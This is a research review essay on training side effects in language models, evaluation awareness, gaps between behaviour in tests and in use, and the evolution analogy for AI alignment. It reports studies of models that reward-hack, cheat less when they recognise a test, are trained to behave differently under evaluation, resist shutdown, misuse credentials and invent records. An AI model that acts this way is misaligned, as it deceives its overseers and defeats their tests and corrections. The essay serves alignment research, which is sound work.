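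Dilution hid the problem more than it removed it, but further training on good examples worked better in this experiment. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the formatting cue, though this was still about ten times the rate without the cue.

An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of a notorious dictator in 31% of tests. Training with an inoculation prompt reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs when researchers left the prompt out of the test. When they included it, the rate was close to 100%. Prompts that shared a few words with it or gave the opposite instruction also brought the identity back in some runs.

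These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. Two features of MacDiarmid's setting seem to reduce misalignment under the inoculation prompt: the model learns from its own answers, and it writes out its reasoning. After training on false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of other questions under the inoculation prompt when the false answers were its own, and 21.6% when they came from another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% in the original experiment to 3.1%. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the model with the inoculation prompt and variations of it.

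### Rewarding good behaviour in a small share of the data

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training data. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about risks. A language model wrote difficult conversations that each called for one of these traits in one of 12 settings, such as law, education or health. The model being trained might have to help someone stop a medication safely or plan a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for rewarding the answer.

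The researchers trained one model on a mix of 95% standard reinforcement-learning data and 5% these conversations, and compared it with a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on standard data alone. The direct response to the reward was a higher average score on new conversations that tested seven of the traits, at 0.607 for the trained model and 0.406 for the baseline.

They measured the wider effects with 53 evaluations that others built independently of the training data, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

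In a second experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
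| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Answers to questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The gain on coding tasks is the most striking, because it involves the same fault that MacDiarmid's models learned and the health conversations contained no coding tasks.

The researchers tested whether the extra conversations would help regardless of which answers they rewarded. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven, so the reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

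Another possible explanation is that the trained model refused more often. Its refusal rate on the alignment evaluations was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is a drawback for users. To test this explanation, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on questions that neither refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

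That average overstates how far the improvement spread, because seven of the 20 evaluations tested the traits that were trained. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13. On the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, the differences were +0.002 and −0.003. Better answers explain part of the broad improvement, but on some tests the gain disappeared when refusals were excluded.

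Many of the 53 evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outside researchers can't rerun them. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, and the earlier studies of random seeds found that safety traits can differ from run to run. The trained model also solved more software engineering tasks in one test, 30.5% compared with the baseline's 23.4%. This could be another favourable side effect, or the two runs could have differed for reasons unrelated to the traits. Training each version several times would help to show which.

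The good behaviour was also harder to undo. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had received the beneficial training, and the other was a copy from before any of the reinforcement learning. On three general alignment evaluations, the copy's scores fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, and the trained model's fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. But because the copy had received less training overall, this comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial reward provided the protection. That would require a comparison with a model given the same amount of standard reinforcement learning.

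### A persona as a shared cause

One explanation, the persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), covers both the harmful and the beneficial cases. In this account, a language model learns from its original training text to write in the voices of many different characters. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the usual source of its answers. If a training answer fits a dishonest character better than an honest one, training on it makes the dishonest character more likely to supply answers on every subject. Rewarding honest medical advice would have the opposite effect.

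Jagadeesh and colleagues cite two experiments on models' internal activity. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave on many different tasks. Tom Dupré la Tour (2025) found that training on bad advice had suppressed patterns associated with explaining and giving advice. When he reactivated these patterns, the model behaved well again. Both experiments changed the suspected cause directly, so they are stronger evidence than seeing several bad behaviours appear together.

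Pleiotropy in biology is similar: one gene affects several traits. For example, a variant of the DGAT1 gene raises a cow's fat yield and lowers her milk yield. The bull Chief's mutation is different, because breeders can keep his genes for milk without it. If a persona worked like DGAT1, a developer could not reward one of its traits without changing the others.

The experiments suggest that traits are less tightly linked in models than in cattle. A breeder can't change what DGAT1 does to milk, but an inoculation prompt greatly reduced the side effects of hacking while the models continued to hack. A persona can also depend on the prompt, whereas a cow's genes don't change with its surroundings. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, found separate internal representations for misalignment limited to one subject and for general misalignment. Fine-tuning normally produced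 the general kind, but the narrow kind was also possible.

The health experiment is also weaker evidence for a single cause than it appears, because its reward covered beneficial behaviour broadly even though its subject was narrow. A model that learns to be truthful about medicine may also be truthful about code without becoming fairer or more open to correction. A better test would reward one trait in one subject and then measure the other traits.

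### What one good score predicts

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found that scores on different evaluations were only very weakly correlated. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 that randomly shuffled scores produced. If a single disposition governed all the behaviour these evaluations test, models that did well on one should do well on the rest.

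A simple model shows how weak. Suppose that every score is the sum of a general disposition and something specific to the evaluation:

score = a × disposition + specific part

with the score and the disposition both measured in standard deviations. If the specific parts are unrelated, two scores have a correlation of a². A correlation of 0.107 gives an *a* of 0.33, and the disposition then accounts for about 11% of the differences between models on any one evaluation.

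If a developer picks the best of 13 models on one evaluation, that model's expected score is 1.67 standard deviations above the group's average (the selection intensity). On another evaluation whose correlation with the first is 0.107, its expected lead is only 1.67 × 0.107, or 0.18 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 57th percentile. The researchers often found strong correlations between tests meant to measure the same thing, but not between two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks.

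The first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 28.2% of the variance. With only 13 models, some combination always looks important, and shuffled scores gave between 15.3% and 20.8%. Unrelated evaluations would therefore be expected to produce more than half of the 28.2%.

Many evaluations together say more than one. If a developer averages k evaluations whose correlation with each other is r, the average has a correlation with one further evaluation of

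r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.107 and k = 32, the formula gives 0.29. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the first principal component of all the other evaluations to predict each one in turn, and the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288. Adding more evaluations of the same kind would improve the predictions only slightly, because the formula approaches √r, or 0.33, as k grows.

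Part of this common factor is general ability. For example, a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063 and prediction accuracy fell from 0.288 to 0.165.

Scores can be weakly correlated and still share a cause that training can change. OpenAI trains all its models to be good assistants, so they may differ little in their shared disposition, and most of the variation in each score may then come from factors specific to that score. Training can push the disposition well outside its usual range. In the simple model, moving it by three standard deviations raises every score by one standard deviation, even though the correlation between any two scores is only 0.107. A developer can therefore hope for broad effects from training on beneficial traits, but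 can't infer from one good result that a finished model is good in other respects.

### Predicting side effects from the data

Side effects are best found before training, but they may not be evident from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention a set of business-skill examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model. To study many such cases, the researchers built an automatic search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

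Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers. The program fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it and measured one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. Other language models judged how natural the data looked and tried to guess the side effect. In one method, the program then altered descriptions of the most successful datasets and tried again. A search like this can exploit its judges' errors, as in overoptimization, so the researchers checked the results with different judges. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still increased the intended behaviour. One dataset consisted of everyday questions with no sign of distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

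The effects often also appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets raised the same behaviour in all five. Of the datasets whose effects the language models had failed to guess, 53% did so.

Machine-learning researchers were poor at predicting the effects. Twenty-one of them made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, choosing from the list of eight behaviours. Many datasets induced several behaviours, so a random choice was correct half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. But 67% of the datasets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, a random choice would be right 12.5% of the time, while the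 researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

These results don't show how often ordinary training data have surprising effects, because the search selected for them. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. The collection is more useful for testing ways to predict such effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that a developer should have a language model examine new training data, but the model's guesses can only help the developer choose which behaviours to test.

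### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer can also look for side effects afterwards, without deciding in advance what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. The original and altered models answer the same prompts, which a program has grouped by topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes a difference between the two models. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, scores how well new answers fit the description of one model or the other. The procedure keeps the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

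Pope and colleagues tested the procedure by instructing a model to adopt each of 36 known character traits. The procedure identified the trait in every run, even though they counted only descriptions based on prompts about other traits.

They then examined real changes to models. They had edited ten facts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, including one about the capital of Albania. When asked about other things, the edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. A second model had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and, as a side effect, rejected harm and deception more consistently than the original model.

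The third case, a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, shows how much the prompts matter. None of 135 proposed differences passed the check when the prompts were about character and values. When the prompts asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, an average of ten out of 50 passed, and those described vaguer and less accurate completions.

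The procedure costs about $0.09 per proposed difference, or about $18 for the 200 differences tested for each model, so developers could afford to run it on every important version of a model. But it examines typical answers, so it will miss rare failures. It would also miss the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, unless some prompts happened to contain the right cue.

### Defences that suppress harmless traits

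A method that prevents a bad trait from spreading may also stop a model from learning something useful from the same data. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on answers that expressed a malicious persona entirely in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the malice and still let the model learn to write in capitals.

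They compared inoculation prompts with preventative steering. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. The developer removes the pattern afterwards, as with an inoculation prompt. The table gives the results at moderate strength, with malice scored from 0 to 100.

| Defence during training | Malice score afterwards | Text in capitals afterwards |
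|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Inoculation reduced malice by about two-thirds, but it also reduced the harmless habit of using capitals by almost half. The researchers had chosen settings that kept at least about half of the capitals. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals.

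A prompt may have this effect because it lowers the loss during fine-tuning. The loss for a training answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p is 1%, the loss is 4.6. If an inoculation prompt raises p to 50%, the loss is 0.7, which leaves much less to learn. A prompt that makes the whole answer more likely can reduce what the model learns from the answer's style as well as its malice. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts lowered the loss on malicious answers. Preventative steering sometimes raised the loss and still worked, so lower loss can't explain both methods.

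The choice between steering and inoculation also depends on when the developer discovers the problem. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already strongly malicious and continued to train it on the same data. Its malice score ended 61 points lower with steering than without a defence, but the difference was only 0.7 points with three inoculation prompts used in rotation. Inoculation worked better with a single fixed prompt, but it still removed far less of the existing malice than steering did.

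The harmless habit might be medical vocabulary or a company's preferred format, and a developer who tested only for malice would not notice the loss.

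## Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. The models behaved well on standard questions, but often badly when a prompt resembled the insecure code. A developer who tested them only on standard questions would have learned little about how they behave as coding assistants. Breeders have a similar problem when they select among animals raised on good feed, but the offspring will live on farms with poor feed. In *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, Falconer (1952) proposed treating performance in two environments as two genetically correlated traits. Selection in one environment then changes performance in the other as a correlated response.

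For AI models, the two environments are the test and ordinary use. If a developer selects on the test, the gain in use depends on the correlation between the models' true levels in the two settings. When spread and accuracy are the same in both, the correlated-response formula reduces to

gain in use = gain in test × correlation

With a correlation of 0.4, a gain of 10 points in the test is worth 4 points in use.

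### Mice on two diets

In *Selection for growth on normal and reduced protein diets in mice* (1987), Nielsen and Andersen bred mice for growth between three and nine weeks of age. Some lines ate a normal diet with 19.3% protein, and others ate one with 5.1%. On each diet, the researchers bred three lines for fast growth, three for slow growth and three without selection. After six generations, they tested half the mice of every line on each diet. The table gives the gains of the fast-growing lines over the unselected lines, calculated from the published averages.

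| Diet during selection | Gain on normal diet | Gain on low-protein diet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.35 g | 0.63 g |
| Low-protein | 2.62 g | 4.30 g |

Less than a fifth of the gain from selection on the normal diet carried over to the low-protein diet, but about three-fifths of the gain from selection on the low-protein diet carried over to the normal one. Nielsen and Andersen estimated the genetic correlation from the differences between fast and slow lines, after correcting for spread and heritability. They got 0.16 from selection on the normal diet and 0.51 from selection on the low-protein diet. In theory the two estimates should agree. Since they don't, a single correlation describes these mice only roughly.

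Selection also changed how much diet affected growth. Unselected mice from the normal-diet lines grew 6.0 g more on the normal diet than on the low-protein diet, and selection for fast growth on the normal diet widened that difference to 8.7 g. Selection for fast growth on the low-protein diet narrowed the difference from 4.6 g to 2.9 g. A developer who selects models for good behaviour in a test that brings out good behaviour could likewise widen the gap between how models behave in the test and how they behave in use.

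An earlier experiment gave a similar result. In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, Falconer (1960) found that selection on good food improved growth only on good food, whereas selection on poor food, diluted with ground oat husks, improved growth on both. He advised breeders to select under the worst conditions the animals would have to face. In *Selection in different environments*, Falconer (1990) found no theoretical reason why selection in poor conditions should generally give the best average performance. He still recommended selecting in the environment of use, although three experiments had found no difference between the gains from selecting there and the gains carried over from selecting elsewhere.

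An exception is when performance is much harder to measure in use than in the test, for example because serious failures are rare. Selecting on the test can then work better even if test performance correlates only weakly with performance in use, as with the easily measured indicator of long-task ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models, reported that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

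More recent rates are higher. OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, its coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of cases from real use. The mentions in real use show that models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

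Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that the model is aware of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge gave 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts a score of 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

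These percentages measure more than recognition, because a high score requires that noticing the test affected a choice. A model that notices a test and behaves as usual causes no problem for selection. But the percentages don't show whether noticing made the choice better or worse, or by how much. According to cheema, the system card contains almost no estimate of this, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other test results.

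### How recognition changes behaviour

To measure an effect on behaviour, researchers have to change what a model believes about its situation or compare tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did both at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. In their test, agents were supposed to respect warnings they came across during a task. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look worse than they were.

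The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the direction. Some inferred that it measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. A model that mistakes a warning for such an instruction has a reason to ignore it. Attempts with this wrong guess succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for attempts with the right guess. Success also rose when the researchers told the models the right purpose and fell when they told them the wrong one, so the guesses probably do affect behaviour.

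Just telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most cases the models already suspected a test. Hsu and Arnesen also matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Other experiments found that a model can look better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two Anthropic models on a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The newer model's advantage was 46 points with the announcement and 23 points without it. A developer who compared them only in announced tests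 would have picked the right model but overestimated the improvement by a factor of two. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one line of text in one artificial environment.

Researchers can also alter the suspected signal directly. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that weakened one of a model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

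The size of the effect depends on the trait as well as the model. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues told ten models to follow rules that conflicted with values such as sympathy or autonomy. They sometimes added that the answers might be monitored and sometimes that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the models followed the rules 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told their answers might be monitored. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from particular pairings of model and value. A developer who measures the correlation between behaviour in tests and in use for one trait therefore can't assume that it holds for another. However, the rules were worded differently for each value, so part of this variation may come from the wording.

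### When a gap misleads selection

A gap between test and use makes selection less effective only when the gap differs between models. If every model scored 20 points lower in the test than in use, their order would stay the same and the correlation between the two scores would be 1. In OpenAI's comparison, the six gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, with a standard deviation of roughly 10.

Suppose success in use also has a standard deviation of 10 points, is unrelated to the size of the gap, and neither measurement contains chance error. Test scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 points, and their correlation with success in use is 10/14.1, or 0.71. The model with the highest test score out of 20 leads the average by 1.87 × 14.1 = 26.4 points in the test but only 1.87 × 0.71 × 10 = 13.2 points in use. Half of the apparent lead disappears, and scoring the same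 test more carefully would not recover it.

Six models are too few to establish how strongly behaviour in tests correlates with behaviour in use. If the observed correlation were 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.26 to 0.96.

### Why passing tests fits several dispositions

The correlation describes a group of models, but a developer about to release one model may want to infer from its good test results that it will also behave well elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that test results can't establish this under three assumptions: the developer observes only a finite set of interactions, models may respond to cues correlated with being tested, and at least two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour elsewhere.

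The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the model's responses, each given what the tester wrote before it, averaged over the cues that the test may contain. Each response in the test has the same probability under both dispositions, so each possible record does too. No rule for interpreting the results can therefore tell the dispositions apart, even if the same tests are repeated.

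The ordinary score in the BERT runs didn't measure whether the models used word order. In this argument, the test may measure exactly the right trait, but the model can tell the test from ordinary use. If 3,000 test cases were a random sample of real use and the model couldn't recognise them as tests, passing them all would show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of real cases. If it can recognise them, that limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

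Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they are present only half the time. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes a risky short cut when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 episodes, the first failed in 0.009% of tests and the second in 0.008%, a difference that could easily be chance. In use, the first failed in 0.024% of cases and the second in 48.4%. An agent that relied on the guardrails to find its way would also pass the tests and fail in use, even if it had no second goal.

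A better test could easily separate the two in this example. Guardrails were missing in half the cases in use, so the second agent must have failed in roughly 97% of the layouts without them. Testing it on a handful of those layouts would have exposed it. The theorem applies to any fixed set of tests, but a developer can choose the next test with a particular alternative in mind.

A second example uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to give one harmless label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced ordinary use. The model did this perfectly on new questions when the announcements kept their original wording. When they were reworded, it gave the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to respond differently when told it is being evaluated,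 but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a disposition.

The third assumption matters most because it presupposes that a suitable pair of dispositions exists. The theorem therefore shows that tests alone cannot give certainty, and the practical question is how much other evidence can narrow the possibilities.

### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

More realistic tests leave a model less to respond to. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit for this:

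difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

The left side is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between test and use. *I* is the information, in natural-log units, that the model's observations contain about which setting it is in, if the two are equally common. If a cue lets the model guess the setting correctly 60% of the time, *I* is 0.020 and the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most 20 percentage points. With 90% correct guesses, the limit is 86 points.

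OpenAI's six models were far from the low end, each mentioning an evaluation in at least 57.0% of test cases and at most 23.5% of real ones. Sorting an equal mix of test and real cases by these remarks alone would give the right answer at least about 67% of the time. Mentioning a test is itself a behaviour, and its probability differed by at least 33.5 points between tests and real use, so the limit on such differences can't be lower than that for these models. Test settings also have to be updated to stay realistic. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even when it is built from real conversations.

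Monitoring models in use gives developers evidence from a setting their tests left out, much as group cages did for breeders who had tested hens alone. OpenAI took this approach after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal use. It turned the failures it observed into new tests and reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production, though it gives no figures for the correlation. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

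Evidence from inside a model can distinguish dispositions that produce the same answers. The experiment with the damped signal, for example, revealed misaligned behaviour that the ordinary audit had partly missed. Santos-Grueiro cautions that researchers still can't show that a particular internal feature corresponds to good behaviour in every setting. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can also help, but rewarding a model for not showing a warning sign can make that sign less informative. OpenAI says it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders.

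Prior knowledge matters because the theorem treats all dispositions alike, however improbable. Suppose a developer's training method produces a sound model 90% of the time, a model with obvious faults 9% of the time, and a model that behaves well only in tests 1% of the time. If the tests catch every obvious fault, a model that passes has a 90/91 (98.9%) chance of being sound. The tests remove most of the risk, but the odds of a sound model against one that behaves well only in tests remain 90 to 1. The 1% figure is hard to justify. It depends on how the model was trained and may be much higher after strong selection on the same tests.

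### Tests that find faults

The theorem limits what a developer can learn from good results, but tests can still reveal faults. OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which search for failures using a large amount of computing power. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, these audits caught models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and models that invented records without telling the user.

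The audits exposed some of the models' faults, whether or not the models recognised the tests, which is evidence against the view that models always pass safety tests by recognising them. The audits may have missed other faults, and Hsu and Arnesen's results leave open the possibility that a model behaves worse in a test than in use. But a developer can investigate a possible fault before release, and a false alarm usually does less harm than releasing a model that exceeds its authority.

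### Repeated selection on an imperfect test

Developers also build new models from the data, designs and weights of earlier ones, so the effects of selection can accumulate. Eicher (2026) simulated this process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal and a true value. Models whose beliefs score better on the test leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test signal is positive but its true value is negative.

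If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This gives 25% with no correlation and 10% with a correlation of 0.8. After selection, the average share was 34.7% with no correlation and zero with a perfect one. The average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 as the correlation rose from zero to perfect. The final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only that score could hardly have told the best population from the worst.

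Stronger selection mainly made these populations settle sooner, because it could only act on the beliefs they started with. Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, one of them deceptive, and let mutation introduce new beliefs. Under strong selection, the test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero.

In another version with the three clusters, 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The increase is smaller than it looks because the final figure includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, even those from the neutral cluster, whose average value is only just above zero.

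Eicher also tried several remedies. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.060. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test score by 0.101. Eicher regards the lower score as economically destructive. For a developer who wants the true value, the lower score would be a loss only if customers or investors judged the model by it.

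Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the true value by 0.122, with no significant change in the score. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the simulation can't show whether all three parts are necessary. It also assumes the correlation between signal and value, which developers still have to measure for real models.

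## Humans, dogs and foxes as comparisons for AI training

Eicher simulated repeated selection on an imperfect test. Natural selection has gone on for far longer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat its results as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as they can, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that rewarding an AI for pursuing an aim won't reliably produce an AI that has this aim. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

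1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by a single score, the number of copies of their genes that they passed on, either directly or through relatives.
2. Humans don't pursue that score for its own sake. They want things that used to raise it, such as sex and sweet food, even when those things no longer do.
3. Reward training also shapes a system by a score, without writing an aim into it.
4. Developers therefore can't expect a capable AI to pursue what they rewarded, especially in conditions unlike its training.

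Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes people that evolution did not produce. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would stop eating sweets once doing so reduced their chances of surviving or reproducing. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they used more resources than they contributed.

Selection needs variation, which helps explain why humans never evolved to want genetic fitness itself. None of our early ancestors had the concept, so none of them could want it. Their liking for sex did vary, and those who liked it more tended to have more children, so that trait could spread. Language models, by contrast, can often describe what their developers want before reward training starts. A model may therefore sometimes act on that description, and training can reinforce this behavior, but only if it earns more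 reward than alternatives such as copying hints or flattering the user.

The weaker reading of this conclusion is that rewarding an aim doesn't guarantee that the AI will have it. The models that learned to follow wrong hints while earning rewards for correct answers support this without any comparison to evolution. The stronger reading is that a capable AI will depart so far from what its developers rewarded that the result is a catastrophe. Human evolution is a single case, so it provides little evidence of how large the departure would be.

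### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with human evolution altogether. A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Humans look like a precedent because their technology advanced enormously while their brains hardly changed.

Pope explains that jump by the difference in speed between evolution and learning. A person's brain, updating twice a second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. What other animals learn is lost when they die, but humans can pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

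AI training does not waste learning in this way, because developers use most of their computing power to train one network and keep the result. Pope mentions a method that placed one learning process inside another and gave the inner one 10 to 40 times more computation. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. To recreate the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward did not depend on the developer's aims, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene.

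Pope also objects to the use of contraception as evidence, because the argument treats people as if evolution had trained them in ancestral conditions and then released them into the modern world. Each person's brain learns anew from its own surroundings, so an ancient forager and a modern city dweller are more like two models trained on different data than one model in two settings. The difference between them can't show how a trained model will behave when its circumstances change.

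This is a good objection to the comparison, but AI developers do train a model in one set of conditions and use it in another. Experiments on models are the best evidence of what happens then, and they don't all support Pope's optimism. He expected that training a model to do something in one situation would mainly encourage similar actions in similar situations. In the insecure-code experiments, published two years later, training also changed how models behaved on subjects unrelated to code.

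Pope thinks sudden progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data. He considers data collection the riskier of the two because current models get their values mostly from data, but he thinks the risk is manageable. He recommends measuring whether each new method of improving models' abilities weakens the methods that keep them well behaved.

### Whether natural selection had a target

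Another reply disputes the claim that natural selection shaped humans by a single score. In the Price equation, fitness is w, the factor by which a share grows. Suppose a breeder prefers pale moths, and her choices raise a pale-wing gene variant's share from 60% to 67.5%. The variant's fitness is 67.5/60, or 1.125. The breeder selected for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly she did so. The arithmetic is the same if birds select by eating the moths they can see.

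The trait that selection favours can also change. Dark moths became more common in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner. By this account, natural selection gave humans many separate desires that they still have, including a desire to care for children.

Contraception then looks less like a break with the past, because foragers also limited the size of their families, sometimes by killing newborns. Bugos and McCarthy reported in 1984, from fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, whose children can start working early. Modern parents may be weighing the same desires against new burdens.

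The reply is more convincing about selection by the breeder than about selection by birds. The breeder chose which moths reproduced according to taste. In the wild, the favoured colour changed, but only because different colours helped moths survive and reproduce at different times. Similarly, training a program to play Go may favour a tactic against weak opponents and discourage it against strong ones, but it rewards winning throughout.

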